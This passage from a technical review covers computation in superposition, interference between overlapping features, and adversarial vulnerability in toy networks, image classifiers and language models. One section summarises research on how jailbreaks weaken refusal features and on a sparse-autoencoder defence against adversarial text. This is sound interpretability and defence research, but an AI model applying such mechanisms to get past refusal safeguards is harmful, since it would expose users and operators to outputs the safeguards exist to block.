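*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) defines a layer as computing in superposition if it has fewer neurons than output features to compute. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, show that this is possible in principle for the task of computing the AND of every pair of features. They connect each neuron to a random subset of the features and set its bias so that it responds only if at least two of them are active. To read "A and B", they average the neurons whose subsets contain both. Other active features wrongly activate some of these neurons, but the average stays close to the right answer when few features are active. If A is active but B is not, the bound on the error grows with the square of the number of active features.

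A deep network built from such layers would accumulate errors, so Hänni and colleagues add an error-correction layer after each one to reduce the interference between features. With these layers, a network can carry out a long computation on n features with a width on the order of n^(2/3) k², ignoring logarithmic factors. This works for all but a negligible fraction of inputs on which at most k features are active at every stage. Tripling k therefore multiplies the required width by nine, but a frozen network's width is fixed. Error correction also only works if the incoming interference is small enough.

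The "at every stage" requirement matters when features become denser. Ten active features produce 45 true pairs, while 40 produce 780. A real network presumably needs only some of these pairs, but the number of active features can still grow much faster in later layers than at the input.

Computing with features is also more limited than storing them. Shi and colleagues summarise results for families of sparse true-or-false tasks. In these families, storing n outputs takes only about log n dimensions, but a fixed-depth network of width m that can compute every task in the family can handle at most on the order of m²/log m outputs. A layer may therefore hold more features at once than the next layer can compute with.

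### Do language models correct interference?

If a language model removes interference between layers, it should respond to its own features but not to arbitrary mixtures of them. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this on six open models. The researchers rotated an activation vector at an early layer towards a chosen direction and measured how much the activations near the end of the model changed. Small rotations had almost no effect. They found the angle at which the model began to respond clearly for candidate feature directions, such as gender or wealth, and for mixtures of two such directions.

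An exponent p summarises the result. If only the size of a disturbance matters, and both pure directions are equally sensitive, then p is 2 and a mixture takes effect at the same angle as a pure direction. A larger p means the mixture needs a larger angle to take effect. A value of 2 would be a problem for the error-correction hypothesis, because the response would then have at most as many special directions as dimensions, which is too few for features in superposition. In Gemma 2 9B, the median p was 2.3 for directions built from contrasting prompts and about 2.0 for random ones. The other five models also gave values above 2 for the contrast directions.

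The effect is consistent but small. At p = 2.3, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs only about 5% more push than either direction alone. The true effect may be larger, since the candidate directions only approximate the model's features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim checked this on a small denoising network, designed by Dmitry Vaintrob, whose true features are known. With the true feature directions, p was between 3 and 3.4, which means the mixture needed 12–15% more push. Moderately misaligned directions lowered p to between 2.3 and 2.6. They also point out that insensitivity to small disturbances could have another cause, such as a general tendency to pull unusual activations back towards typical ones.

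*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a different kind of correction. In five of seven model families, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer just added. The average cosine similarity between the two contributions is about −0.2, and this pattern develops during training. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match.

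Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this happens because one layer produces several candidate features and the next removes those that do not fit the context. Corrections are most frequent on numbers, dates and punctuation, whose meaning depends heavily on the surrounding text, and they become more frequent as the context gets longer. The pattern is not clear evidence of interference removal, because a removed candidate could be a false signal from overlapping directions or a sensible guess that turned out to be wrong. GPT-2 and the Phi models do not show the pattern, so language models can evidently work without it.

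Neither experiment raised the number of active features far enough to make the correction fail, so we don't know how many it can handle in a real model. The theorems don't give that number either. The positive results assume well-behaved directions and at most k active features, and basis pursuit also requires the directions to be known. The negative results require every feature to be readable on every allowed input, while a model may need only a few features to predict the next word. Borobia and colleagues calculated a worst-case limit for linear rules of between 13 and 45 active features in their trained sets of directions, yet some of those sets come from sparse autoencoders that use 64 active features on every input.

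## Toy networks given unfamiliar combinations of features

In a small network with made-up inputs, experimenters know every feature and can activate as many at once as they like. This should make it easy to test how a network with frozen weights behaves when feature statistics change, but most published experiments instead train a new network for every setting.

### Retrained networks and frozen ones

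In the usual experiment, a density sweep, experimenters train a toy model at each of several densities and compare the results. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) trained 100 toy models, each compressing 20 features into five neurons, at sparsities from 0.1% to 99.9%. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* trained two networks, one of them on adversarial inputs, at each of four densities between 10% and 22%. These sweeps show which arrangement of features training produces at each density, but not how an arrangement fitted to one density performs at another.

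Toy networks can also give misleading results when features are very sparse. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a sweep in which some networks seemed to use superposition even though they had room for every feature. The cause was too little training. A very sparse feature appears in few training batches, so the network learns it slowly. The effect disappeared when training increased from 1,500 steps to 8,000.

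A claim of robustness can also refer to retrained networks. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks to compute "A and B" for every pair of 100 true-or-false inputs, typically with 1,000 neurons and exactly three active inputs. Newgas describes the resulting circuit as robust to changes in sparsity, meaning that networks trained separately with different numbers of active inputs arrive at the same kind of circuit. But with about ten or more active inputs, training tended to find worse solutions, especially in networks with 100 neurons or fewer. For each pair, some of these networks just output 0.4 times the number of active inputs in the pair.

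Newgas's error analysis gives a rough estimate of what happens when the weights are frozen. The readout compares groups of neurons that respond differently to a pair, and every other active input blurs the difference between the groups. To compensate, the readout weights must grow with the square root of the active count. If the active count quadruples and the weights stay frozen, the output for a true pair falls to about half and the noise around it doubles. Retraining the readout would restore the output to full size but amplify the noise by the same factor. By this estimate, the extra active inputs cause the fourfold loss in signal relative to noise, and freezing the weights only adds an error in scale.

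### A network tested away from its training density

*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a toy model by Dan Braun and colleagues in which 50 neurons have to compute a ReLU for each of 100 inputs. Each input is active with probability p and then takes a random value between −1 and 1. Bhagat and colleagues trained networks at various values of p, then froze each one and measured its loss over a range of densities. Every network received 10,000 batches that contained at least one active input, so the networks trained on the sparsest inputs did not get less training.

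Dividing the loss by p gives the average error per appearance of a feature. For comparison, a network that computed 50 of the functions perfectly and ignored the other 50 would have an error of 0.083 per appearance at any density.

The networks fell into two types. Those trained at densities up to about 5% treated all 100 features alike, using several shared neurons to produce about 70% of the correct output for each. They beat the 0.083 baseline on sparse inputs but did less well on dense ones. Networks trained at densities of about 20% or more used one neuron for each of 50 features and barely responded to the rest. Their error per appearance was constant across sparse inputs, as expected when features don't interfere with each other, and they did better on dense inputs. Braun and colleagues had tested each network only at its own training density, which doesn't reveal this difference.

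The theory of interference predicts this result, but the model is a poor example of superposition, as the paper's title indicates. In the original design, a random embedding mixes a little of each input into the target outputs of the others. When Bhagat and colleagues removed this mixing, the networks no longer beat the baseline on sparse inputs. A network trained with mixing also lost its advantage as soon as they continued its training on targets without it. The sparse-trained networks therefore achieve their low loss by imitating the mixing, not by computing 100 functions with 50 neurons. They share neurons between features, so additional active inputs can still disturb the outputs, but the effect may be much larger or smaller in a network that relies on superposition.

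### A 3 and a 0 read as a 5

Raising the density of features makes all combinations of them more common. An experimenter can instead give a network one particular combination that was absent from its training data. Wilkinson and Anley of the security company NCC Group did this with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, in *A Preliminary Investigation Into Interpretable Adversarial Attacks Through Feature Interference in Superposition*.

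Their network extracts up to 128 features from the pixels, and a training penalty keeps most of them inactive. The features then take two routes to the same final classifier. One is direct, and the other compresses them into two dimensions and expands them again, as in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. The direct route classified 95.81% of test images correctly and the compressed route 94.34%, so the bottleneck lowered accuracy on ordinary digits by only about 1.5 percentage points.

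Nearly 40 features shared the plane, compared with five or six in earlier two-dimensional toy models. Most of them responded mainly to one digit, and features for the same digit pointed in similar directions. This similarity does little harm as long as those features occur together. The directions for 5 lay between those for 3 and those for 0, so Wilkinson and Anley expected a mixture of a 3 and a 0 to come out of the bottleneck as a 5.

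To test this, they took one feature for 3s and one for 0s, and added together the pixel patterns that activate each most strongly. The compressed route confidently classified the result as a 5. The direct route scored 3 highest but gave no digit a strong score. They then drew a cruder blend by hand, using only black and white pixels. It activated one feature for 0 and two for 3, and no others. After the bottleneck, four features for 5 were active, and the compressed route again classified the image as a 5.

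Both routes use the same features and classifier, so the bottleneck must be responsible for the 5. But the evidence is only two images, both blends of the same two digits, which Wilkinson and Anley selected after looking at the directions. A blend also has no correct label, so the fair comparison is between a confident wrong answer and a suitably unsure one.

Squeezing ten digits into two dimensions is also extreme compression. Suppose the digits had evenly spaced directions, 36 degrees apart. An equal blend of two digits would then point at a third digit, or midway between two others, for 30 of the 45 possible pairs, and would cancel out for five more, so most unfamiliar pairs would fail. With random directions in 1,000 dimensions, two active features typically change the readout of a third by less than 0.05.

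Wilkinson and Anley acknowledge that a small toy model is very different from a full-size one. To see how overlap changes with width, they trained toy models with up to about 1,000 dimensions at a density of 5% and measured each feature's largest overlap with any other. In moderately wide models, the closest pairs were on average about 8 degrees from a right angle. This deviation rose to about 12 degrees between 256 and 512 dimensions, and they have no convincing explanation for the increase. A deviation of 12 degrees corresponds to an overlap of 0.21, so it would take about five neighbours that close, all fully active, to imitate an absent feature.

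Wilkinson and Anley measured larger overlaps in a public sparse autoencoder for a Gemma 2 model, with about 65,000 directions. Each direction's largest overlap averaged 0.49, and its 27th largest averaged 0.25. Random directions would have a largest overlap below 0.1. At 0.25 each, four active neighbours would be enough to imitate a feature. They leave open how much of this overlap reflects real links in meaning between features. Related features probably occur together often, in which case their overlap may be useful.

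### When co-occurrence helps

In Prieto and colleagues' word network, "December" strengthens the readout of "Christmas", and some features depend almost entirely on this kind of help from other words. Each input represents the words in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs from Wikipedia. "Beatles" is too rare to get a dimension mostly to itself, and when it was the only word in the input, the network recovered almost none of it. In real passages, the network recovered more than half of the word's variance, and the surrounding words improved its readout in 81% of the passages that contained it. The share was also 81% for "Christmas", and it was 100% for "mbar", a unit of air pressure.

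This arrangement needs smaller weights. If each of n features has its own direction of length one, the squared weights add up to n. But if a few co-occurrence patterns account for most of the variation in the data, a network with m dimensions can store those patterns and rebuild each word from them, with squared weights that add up to only m. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours the shared patterns. A ReLU and a negative bias still do some filtering, for example when a passage mentions the members of the band but not its name. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear readout could recover the 522 most frequent words, while 4,073 others needed a nonlinear one.

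Sparse autoencoders show a similar tendency. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) reports that when an autoencoder's architecture allows more freedom, features that are active together shift towards decoder directions that reinforce each other.

More co-occurrence therefore doesn't always increase error. A network like this could do well on an archive where each page contains more of the words that usually appear together. When Prieto and colleagues used longer passages, the average number of active words rose, but the number of patterns needed to explain 95% of the variance fell. However, this result compares datasets and doesn't show how a network fitted to short passages would perform on long ones.

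A small example suggests that the help can turn into harm when correlations change, though this is largely inference. In the example, a layer with one dimension represents two binary features that always occur together in training, each with a density of 1%. With biases at zero, the layer can store both features in the same direction with length 1/√2, so each readout is half the sum of the two features. When both features are present, both readouts are 1, and the loss is zero.

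Now suppose the features become independent but keep their density of 1%. When either feature appears, it now almost always appears alone, and the layer reads out ½ for both the present feature and the absent one. The average loss rises from zero to 0.0099. Storing the features in opposite directions, as in the earlier two-feature layer, would keep it at 0.0002. The frozen layer fails because it relied on the features occurring together, which they now do a hundred times less often, even though the average number of active features hasn't changed.

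Prieto and colleagues measured part of this effect. A single word is an unfamiliar combination for a network trained on long passages, and "Christmas" alone gives a readout of about 0.2 instead of 1. They attribute this to the negative bias, which prevents false readouts but weakens true ones in unusual contexts. The effect is stronger for "mbar", which the network cannot reconstruct at all in an unusual context. They didn't test a trained network on text with different correlations. When they repeated the work on a second collection of web text, they trained new networks on it.

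A frozen network would probably read some words too low and others too high on such text. A word that appears without its usual companions would lose their support, and words with negative overlaps could lower its readout further, in the worst case to zero. A passage with unusually many of a word's companions, but not the word itself, could exceed the margin that the bias provides and produce a false readout.

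In a controlled test, Barin Pacela and colleagues found that linear probes and sparse autoencoders failed on a pairing of concepts that was absent from the data they were fitted to. A method that used the true feature directions to work out the concepts in each input separately recovered them almost perfectly, so the activations still contained the information.

### Routing features to separate experts

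Separating features might reduce the trouble they cause by sharing dimensions. A mixture-of-experts model splits part of its network into blocks called experts, and a small router chooses one or a few of them for each input. Many large language models use this design to save computation. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) built toy versions to study how the design affects superposition. In one comparison, a model with three experts of two dimensions each stored about eight of 20 features, while an ordinary model with six dimensions stored about ten. Any two features could interfere in the ordinary model, but features routed to different experts did not interfere.

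This separation came with lower accuracy. With 100 features and 20 dimensions in total, the ordinary model had a lower loss at every density, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. As before, new networks were trained for each density.

Routing can also make a network miss features when they appear in unfamiliar combinations. Suppose two features belong to different experts and the router can choose only one expert per input. If both features are present, they can't interfere, but the network misses one of them unless the chosen expert also stores it. Results from Chaudhari and colleagues suggest this could happen often. They trained networks with 100 features and ten experts, with each expert initially assigned a set of features. Among experts that ended up storing exactly one feature without superposition, the router always chose the right expert when that feature was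 the only active one. When other features were active too, it chose that expert only 24% of the time, compared with 10% for an average input.

An expert can also specialise in a combination of features. In a model with two features and three experts of one dimension each, the best network used one expert for inputs with only the first feature, another for inputs with only the second, and the third for inputs with both. Its loss was 0.025, compared with 0.08 for a network that sent every input to one expert.

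Chaudhari and colleagues show that a model with a separate expert for every possible set of active features would have no interference, as long as the number of active features never exceeded the number of dimensions in an expert. With 100 features and five active at once, such a model would need about 75 million experts. A realistic router has to learn from its training data which combinations should get their own expert, so it may well send an unfamiliar combination to a poorly suited one. In a transformer, all experts also read from and write to the same activation vector, and routing doesn't stop features from overlapping there.

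## Adversarial inputs that exploit overlapping features

Someone who wants the network to fail can also create unfamiliar combinations of features. An adversarial example is an input with a small change that makes a model give a wrong answer, although a person would still give the right one. For example, a change to the pixels that is too faint to see can make an image classifier label a truck as a car. If the network's features overlap, such an attack is a combination shift chosen by the attacker, who looks for the features that do the most harm together, however rarely natural inputs combine them. Unlike Wilkinson and Anley's blend of a 3 and a 0, the altered input still has a correct label.

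### How much choice adds

In a layer with 1,000 dimensions and random feature directions, 40 active features with random values of 1 or −1 typically cause interference of about 0.2 on another feature's readout, by the √(k/d) rule. The average absolute overlap between two directions is about 0.025, so an attacker who chooses the signs so that all 40 contributions add up can raise the interference to 40 × 0.025, or about 1.0. This makes an absent feature look fully present. An attacker who can also pick the best 40 features out of 10,000 can raise the interference to about 4.0.

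Activating 40 features at full strength would probably change the input visibly, so a more realistic attacker changes many features slightly. Suppose the attacker can move all 10,000 features up or down, as long as the change has a total length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) of at most ε. Moving each feature in proportion to its overlap with the target has the largest effect. It shifts the target's readout by about ε√(n/d), where n is the number of features, or 3.2ε in this layer. A total change of length 0.16 is then enough to cross a threshold of 0.5, and each feature typically changes by only 0.0016. If the features were at right angles, the attacker would have to change the target feature itself by 0.5.

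The attacker's advantage in this calculation depends on how many features the network stores per dimension, regardless of how many the original input activates. Sparse inputs therefore offer little protection. The network's biases don't help much either, because training fitted them to the interference that ordinary inputs produce.

### Superposition and robustness in toy models

Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022 that superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial attacks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested whether superposition and this vulnerability affect each other, using toy models with 100 features in 20 dimensions.

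They first trained 30 models at densities from 100% down to 10%. For each input, they looked for the change that most increased the reconstruction error, limiting its size to 10% of the average input's length. The models trained on sparser features stored more features per dimension and were more vulnerable to attacks. With the kind of attack Elhage and colleagues had used, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99.

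Changing the density also changes the attacker's starting inputs, so this experiment doesn't isolate superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should weaken the trend, because inputs with fewer active features ought to be harder to attack. Their second experiment avoids the problem by comparing models trained at the same density. Some of these models received adversarial training, in which half of the training loss came from attacked inputs. They became more robust and stored fewer features per dimension. In the pair they examined closely, the model without adversarial training had about twice as much overlap between features. Attacks on it activated many interfering features at once, while the robust model's activations stayed sparse.

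The number of features per dimension doesn't fully determine vulnerability. Attacks became less effective around the density where features form opposite pairs, and the adversarially trained models were more robust than expected from their feature counts. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of overlapping features are easier to attack than others.

They then tested versions of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, that had received different amounts of adversarial training. Nobody can measure superposition directly in such a network, so they trained sparse autoencoders on each version and used reconstruction quality as a proxy. With the same number of active latents, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions better. They reasoned that a network with less superposition has fewer features to reconstruct and less interference between them.

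If adversarial training makes a network's activations vary along fewer dimensions, an autoencoder will reconstruct them more easily, however much the features overlap. This would be another explanation for a lower reconstruction error, though Gorton and Lewis say they can't think of one. Shi and colleagues also conclude that untested confounds limit what reconstruction error can show about feature counts and interference. Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition in ResNet18 and see whether robustness changed, so their experiment tests the relationship in only one direction.

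The same autoencoders allow a more direct check on the number of active features. In the last stage of ResNet18, clean images activated 126 latents on average, images altered by a weak one-step attack activated 128, and images altered by a stronger attack that takes many small steps activated 351. In the earlier stages, the stronger attack raised the count by 12% to 39%. The increase to 351 would be expected if false activations in one layer feed into the next and accumulate. However, an autoencoder fitted to ordinary activations may itself produce false activations when it receives unusual ones, so some of the extra latents may not correspond to anything the network represents.

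### Predicting an attack from the geometry

If interference causes these failures, the overlaps between features should determine which attacks work. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues tested this with a small classification task in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026). Each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. A linear network compresses the evidence into a few dimensions and then computes a score for each class. Because finding the correct class only requires adding up the evidence, the experimenters can recompute it after an attack and exclude attacks that changed the correct class.

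For this network, the best attack has a formula. Let w_s be the direction that the network uses to score the original class, w_t the direction for the class the attacker wants, and W_e the matrix that maps inputs to the hidden layer. The change that most increases the second score relative to the first is

δ ∝ W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s)

The attacker therefore changes the evidence for each class in proportion to the overlap between that class's direction and w_t − w_s. Stevinson and colleagues give an example with three classes in a plane, where class 1 has the direction (1, 0) and class 2 has (0, 1). If class 3 lies halfway between them, the best attack from class 1 to class 2 lowers the evidence for class 1, raises the evidence for class 2 by the same amount, and leaves the evidence for class 3 unchanged. If class 3 instead points along (1, −1), the best attack also lowers the evidence for class 3,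 by 1.4 times as much as the evidence for class 1. The overlap lets the attacker use the evidence for class 3 even though it has no bearing on whether class 1 or class 2 has more evidence. With the same budget, the gap between the first two scores moves 1.4 times as far as it did in the first case.

Stevinson and colleagues compared this formula with attacks found by a standard search, which repeatedly steps in the direction that increases the network's error fastest. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions scored about zero. An independent replication in 2026 let the search continue past the network's first wrong answer and got 1.00 in both cases.

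The match between the attacks and the formula is weaker evidence for interference than it seems, because a gradient-based search in a linear network should find the best attack direction whether or not the features overlap. In the replication, attacks matched the formula just as well when every class had its own dimension, but those attacks failed to change the network's answer.

Varying the amount of superposition is a better test. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it stored the classes at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. The table shows the share of inputs that networks still classified correctly under attack in the original experiment and the replication.

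| Classes per dimension | Original, 2 dimensions | Replication, 2 dimensions | Original, 5 dimensions | Replication, 5 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 100% | 92.0% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 79.5% | 87.2% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 31.0% | 50.4% | 59.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 18.7% | 33.5% | 30.1% |

Accuracy under attack falls steadily in every column. The replication's longer training and stronger search probably account for most of the differences. Shi and colleagues point out that the comparison with no superposition changes the number of dimensions relative to the number of classes. So it doesn't compare overlapping and non-overlapping directions for the same classes in the same space, which would be impossible with more classes than dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues came closer to isolating overlap by keeping one class at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the other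 classes then left the evidence for that class unchanged.

### Why attacks transfer

An attack designed for one network often works on another trained separately. Stevinson and colleagues attribute this to similarities in how the two networks' features are arranged. Rotating all of a network's feature directions together leaves their overlaps unchanged, so two networks whose arrangements differ only by a rotation have the same best attacks.

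The test used networks trained from different random starting points on three kinds of data. When the inputs for different classes were independent, the networks arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between networks. When classes came in pairs that tended to be active together, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours were often active together, nearly all the networks learned the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. In the replication, the transfer rates were somewhat different but followed the same order.

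Which features appear together in the training data therefore affects which combinations later cause errors, and networks trained on similar data may share these weak points. The replication also varied how often paired features appeared together. The features in a pair stayed nearly at right angles when the network had enough dimensions, but when it had too few, they collapsed onto a shared direction as they appeared together more often. If the two later appeared separately, the network would confuse them, as in the earlier one-dimensional example.

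### Image classifiers with a narrow last layer

The same geometry appears in larger networks, although its effect on robustness is harder to see. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a bottleneck of two to ten dimensions inserted just before the final layer. For each successful attack, they measured how strongly the pixel changes pushed each class's score up or down. They compared this with the pattern expected from the overlaps in the final layer, leaving out the original class and the class the attack produced because those two would agree in any case.

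The correlation fell from 0.89 with a bottleneck of two dimensions to 0.16 with ten, one per class. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it fell from 0.61 to 0.34 as the bottleneck widened from 20 dimensions to 100. The pattern can also appear without a bottleneck. Stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions the activations effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. So classes can still overlap considerably in a wide layer if training leaves most of its dimensions unused.

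Widening the bottleneck changed the form of the attacks but didn't prevent them. With two dimensions, the transformers classified 57.6% of clean images correctly and 11.5% of attacked ones. With ten dimensions, they reached 89.1% on clean images but only 13.8% under attack. The attacks therefore caused errors on about 80% of the images the two-dimensional transformers had classified correctly, and about 85% for the ten-dimensional ones. In the toy networks, by contrast, removing superposition eliminated almost all successful attacks.

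Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that low capacity isn't the cause of the vulnerability. Accuracy on blurred or noisy images rose and fell with clean accuracy, while accuracy under attack stayed low throughout. Removing most of the overlap from the last layer also did almost nothing for robustness. Interference in earlier layers may be responsible, since the bottleneck doesn't remove any superposition already there, but the experiment can't establish this. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability. They write that attacks exploit whichever weakness requires the smallest change, and that in a network with plenty of capacity this may be something other than superposition.

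### Adversarial training that adds features

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* reports that adversarial training sometimes reduced superposition and sometimes increased it in image classifiers ranging from networks with a single hidden layer to ResNet-18. If superposition were the main cause of adversarial examples, the training should have reduced it consistently.

The paper measures superposition as the effective number of features divided by the number of neurons. To get the effective number, it calculates each sparse autoencoder latent's share of the total activation, then takes the exponential of the entropy of these shares. Four latents with equal shares count as four features. If one latent has 97% of the activation and three others have 1% each, they count as about 1.2.

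Adversarial training increased the effective number of features by up to a factor of two on two-class tasks, but reduced it by as much as 60% on ten-class tasks. Small networks tended to lose features, while large ones tended to gain them. In ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the number in deep layers increased as much as fourfold. The paper proposes that networks with spare capacity become robust by adding defensive features, while those short of capacity have to drop features.

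This may be compatible with Gorton and Lewis's ResNet18 result, despite seeming to contradict it. They trained their autoencoders on networks that classify ImageNet, a much harder task with 1,000 classes, where the capacity account would predict a loss of features. It's hard to be sure, because reconstruction error and effective features are different measures, and each depends on how well an autoencoder works. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* recommends using its counts only to compare networks under identical settings.

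A higher effective count also doesn't necessarily mean more harmful interference. The count rises when activation spreads more evenly over the same latents, even if their directions don't change. Added features do little harm if they rarely occur together or if the network moves the most dangerous overlaps to pairs that an attacker can't easily exploit. These results therefore show that robust networks don't always have fewer features, but they leave open whether they have less exploitable overlap.

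Another objection comes from Huang and colleagues, who found in 2022 that deep, narrow networks were harder to attack than shallow, wide ones of similar size and accuracy. If narrow layers need more superposition, the deep, narrow networks should have been easier to attack. One reply is that two networks with the same features and total number of neurons should have about the same amount of superposition, whatever their shape. This works only if deep networks distribute their features across layers. If a layer has to pass on a fixed amount of information about each input, a narrow one still has to pack more into each neuron. The objection is still reasonable, though nobody measured the overlaps in these networks, and depth may affect robustness in other ways.

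### Fragile patterns in the data

The main rival explanation is that adversarial examples come from the data. Ilyas and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that images contain "non-robust features", patterns that help predict the class but that a small change can reverse. People don't notice these patterns, but using them makes a classifier more accurate.

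The best-known experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019) started with images altered to fool a classifier. The researchers labelled each image with the wrong class that the attack had aimed for and trained a new network on this data. Nearly every label would look wrong to a person. The new network still classified ordinary images well, so the alterations must have contained patterns that also help predict those classes in ordinary images.

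Gorton and Lewis propose that, because of superposition, adversarial alterations activate interfering combinations of features that are each normally useful. Training on the altered inputs would therefore still teach the network something about the real classes. Stevinson and colleagues argue that whether a feature is fragile depends partly on how the network stores it. The same feature could be robust if its direction is at right angles to the directions that determine the network's answer, but fragile if it overlaps with them.

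The accounts differ about what would happen in a network with enough dimensions for every feature. If fragile patterns in the data are enough to cause adversarial examples, such a network would still be vulnerable. The toy classifier without superposition resisted every attack, but its task contained no fragile patterns, so this doesn't settle the question. All the evidence for a class counted equally, and the class with the most evidence was correct by definition. A fairer test would add weak but predictive inputs to the task and compare networks with and without enough dimensions.

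*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* tries to combine the two accounts by proposing that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, and that superposition falls because fewer features remain. The paper uses the same kind of toy model as Gorton and Lewis, with 100 features in 20 dimensions. In its main experiment, 30 features are strong (multiplied by 6.0) and 70 are weak (multiplied by 0.2). Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every density tested. Networks with ordinary training dropped none at the two lowest densities, 12% and 10%.

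The chosen feature strengths, 6.0 and 0.2, largely determine this result. At a density of 12%, an active strong feature has a value of about 5.6 and an active weak one about 0.19. The attack budget is 10% of the average input's length, or about 1. An attacker can therefore erase or imitate a weak feature with a fifth of the budget, but can change a strong one by less than 20% even with the whole budget. The weak features also make up only about 0.3% of the total squared signal, so the network loses very little by dropping them. The author acknowledges that the models can be sensitive to the ratio between the two strengths. Repeating the experiment at several ratios would show at what ratio the network starts dropping weak features and whether overlap affects this.

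The weak features also only roughly match what Ilyas and colleagues described. The toy model reconstructs its input and has no classes to predict, so its weak features can't be misleading about a label.

The paper's earlier experiment may be more informative. All 100 features in it had the same strength and density, so none was designed to be more fragile than another. Adversarial training still made the networks drop more features than ordinary training did, and the dropped features tended to have more harmful overlaps with the others. The paper attributes this to different classes of features, but the data contained no such classes. The result fits better with the view that adversarial training removes features because storing them together makes the network easier to attack.

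### Adversarial prompts

For language models, the nearest equivalent is a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model do something it has learned to refuse. Attackers have less fine control over text than over pixels, because they can only swap whole tokens. But a long prompt can combine topics and styles that rarely appear together, so it could plausibly activate an unusual set of overlapping features.

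In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) tested whether text can exploit such overlaps in two small models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small. They used sparse autoencoders to find pairs of features with unrelated descriptions but overlapping directions. Adding text that strongly activates one feature to the start of a prompt shifted the model's next-word predictions towards words associated with the other feature, by roughly 10% on their main measure. Larger overlaps produced larger shifts.

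The results in larger models were mixed. Llama 3.1 70B ranked a place name among its 30 most likely next words after 28% of high-overlap snippets and 24% of random ones. For several other kinds of word, the overlaps found in the small models had no clear effect in the larger ones. Even in GPT-2 Small, random snippets prompted numbers more often than high-overlap snippets did (35% against 30%).

Some of the shift may also occur because the overlapping concepts are related in meaning. Gong and colleagues used a language model to compare pairs of features with equally dissimilar descriptions, and it rated the high-overlap pair as more closely related 64% of the time. If two concepts are subtly connected in the training text, a model should assign a higher probability to one after the other appears, so their overlap would be useful. The experiments measured only next-word predictions, so they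 don't show that interference can make a model comply with a harmful request.

Studies of actual jailbreaks suggest that they weaken features. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) examines the 25 features in Llama-3.1-8B ranked highest by its defence method. All 25 were less active when a harmful request came inside a jailbreak, and only six were active on any of the jailbreak examples used to fit the method. The paper concludes that jailbreaks often work by suppressing features that the original request activates, without introducing new ones. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares adversarial prompts with plainly worded versions of the same requests. The model's refusal features were about equally active for both versions when it still refused the adversarial prompt, but not when the jailbreak worked.

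These findings are evidence against the idea that a jailbreak simply overloads the model with extra features. They are still compatible with interference, because active features that point away from a refusal feature would lower its readout, just as a strong feature can hide a weak one in the toy models. But a jailbreak may also disguise the request so that it activates the refusal feature less, and a drop in activation alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

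*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides more indirect evidence by testing a defence that replaces a model's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them. Across six models with 2 billion to 70 billion parameters, the defence cut the median success rate of adversarial text designed for the unmodified models from 55% to 19% for one attack method and from 19% to 10% for another. A sparse reconstruction removes many small components of the activations, so the attacks may have relied on the combined effect of those components. However, text tuned to a model's exact activations might also fail after any other distortion of the same size.

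No study found so far measures how much the features active in a successful jailbreak interfere with one another. Such a study would need good estimates of the model's feature directions to calculate how much of the drop in a refusal feature comes from other active features. Researchers could then remove that contribution from the activations and see whether the model refuses again.

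## A navigation transformer whose failures were traced to interference

A transformer that gives driving directions in Manhattan has 1.5 billion parameters, far more than the toy networks, but its most important features are known in advance because they are street intersections. Researchers also have good estimates of the feature directions and know which features should be active at each step.

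### The task and the incoherent map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) represented Manhattan as a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and labelled each street with one of eight compass directions. Each ride is a short text that gives the origin, the destination and a series of moves such as "N" or "SW", followed by an end marker. They generated each ride by starting at a random intersection, taking up to 100 random legal moves and using the last intersection as the destination. They then trained a transformer to predict the next move, with one pass through 91 million of these random walks.

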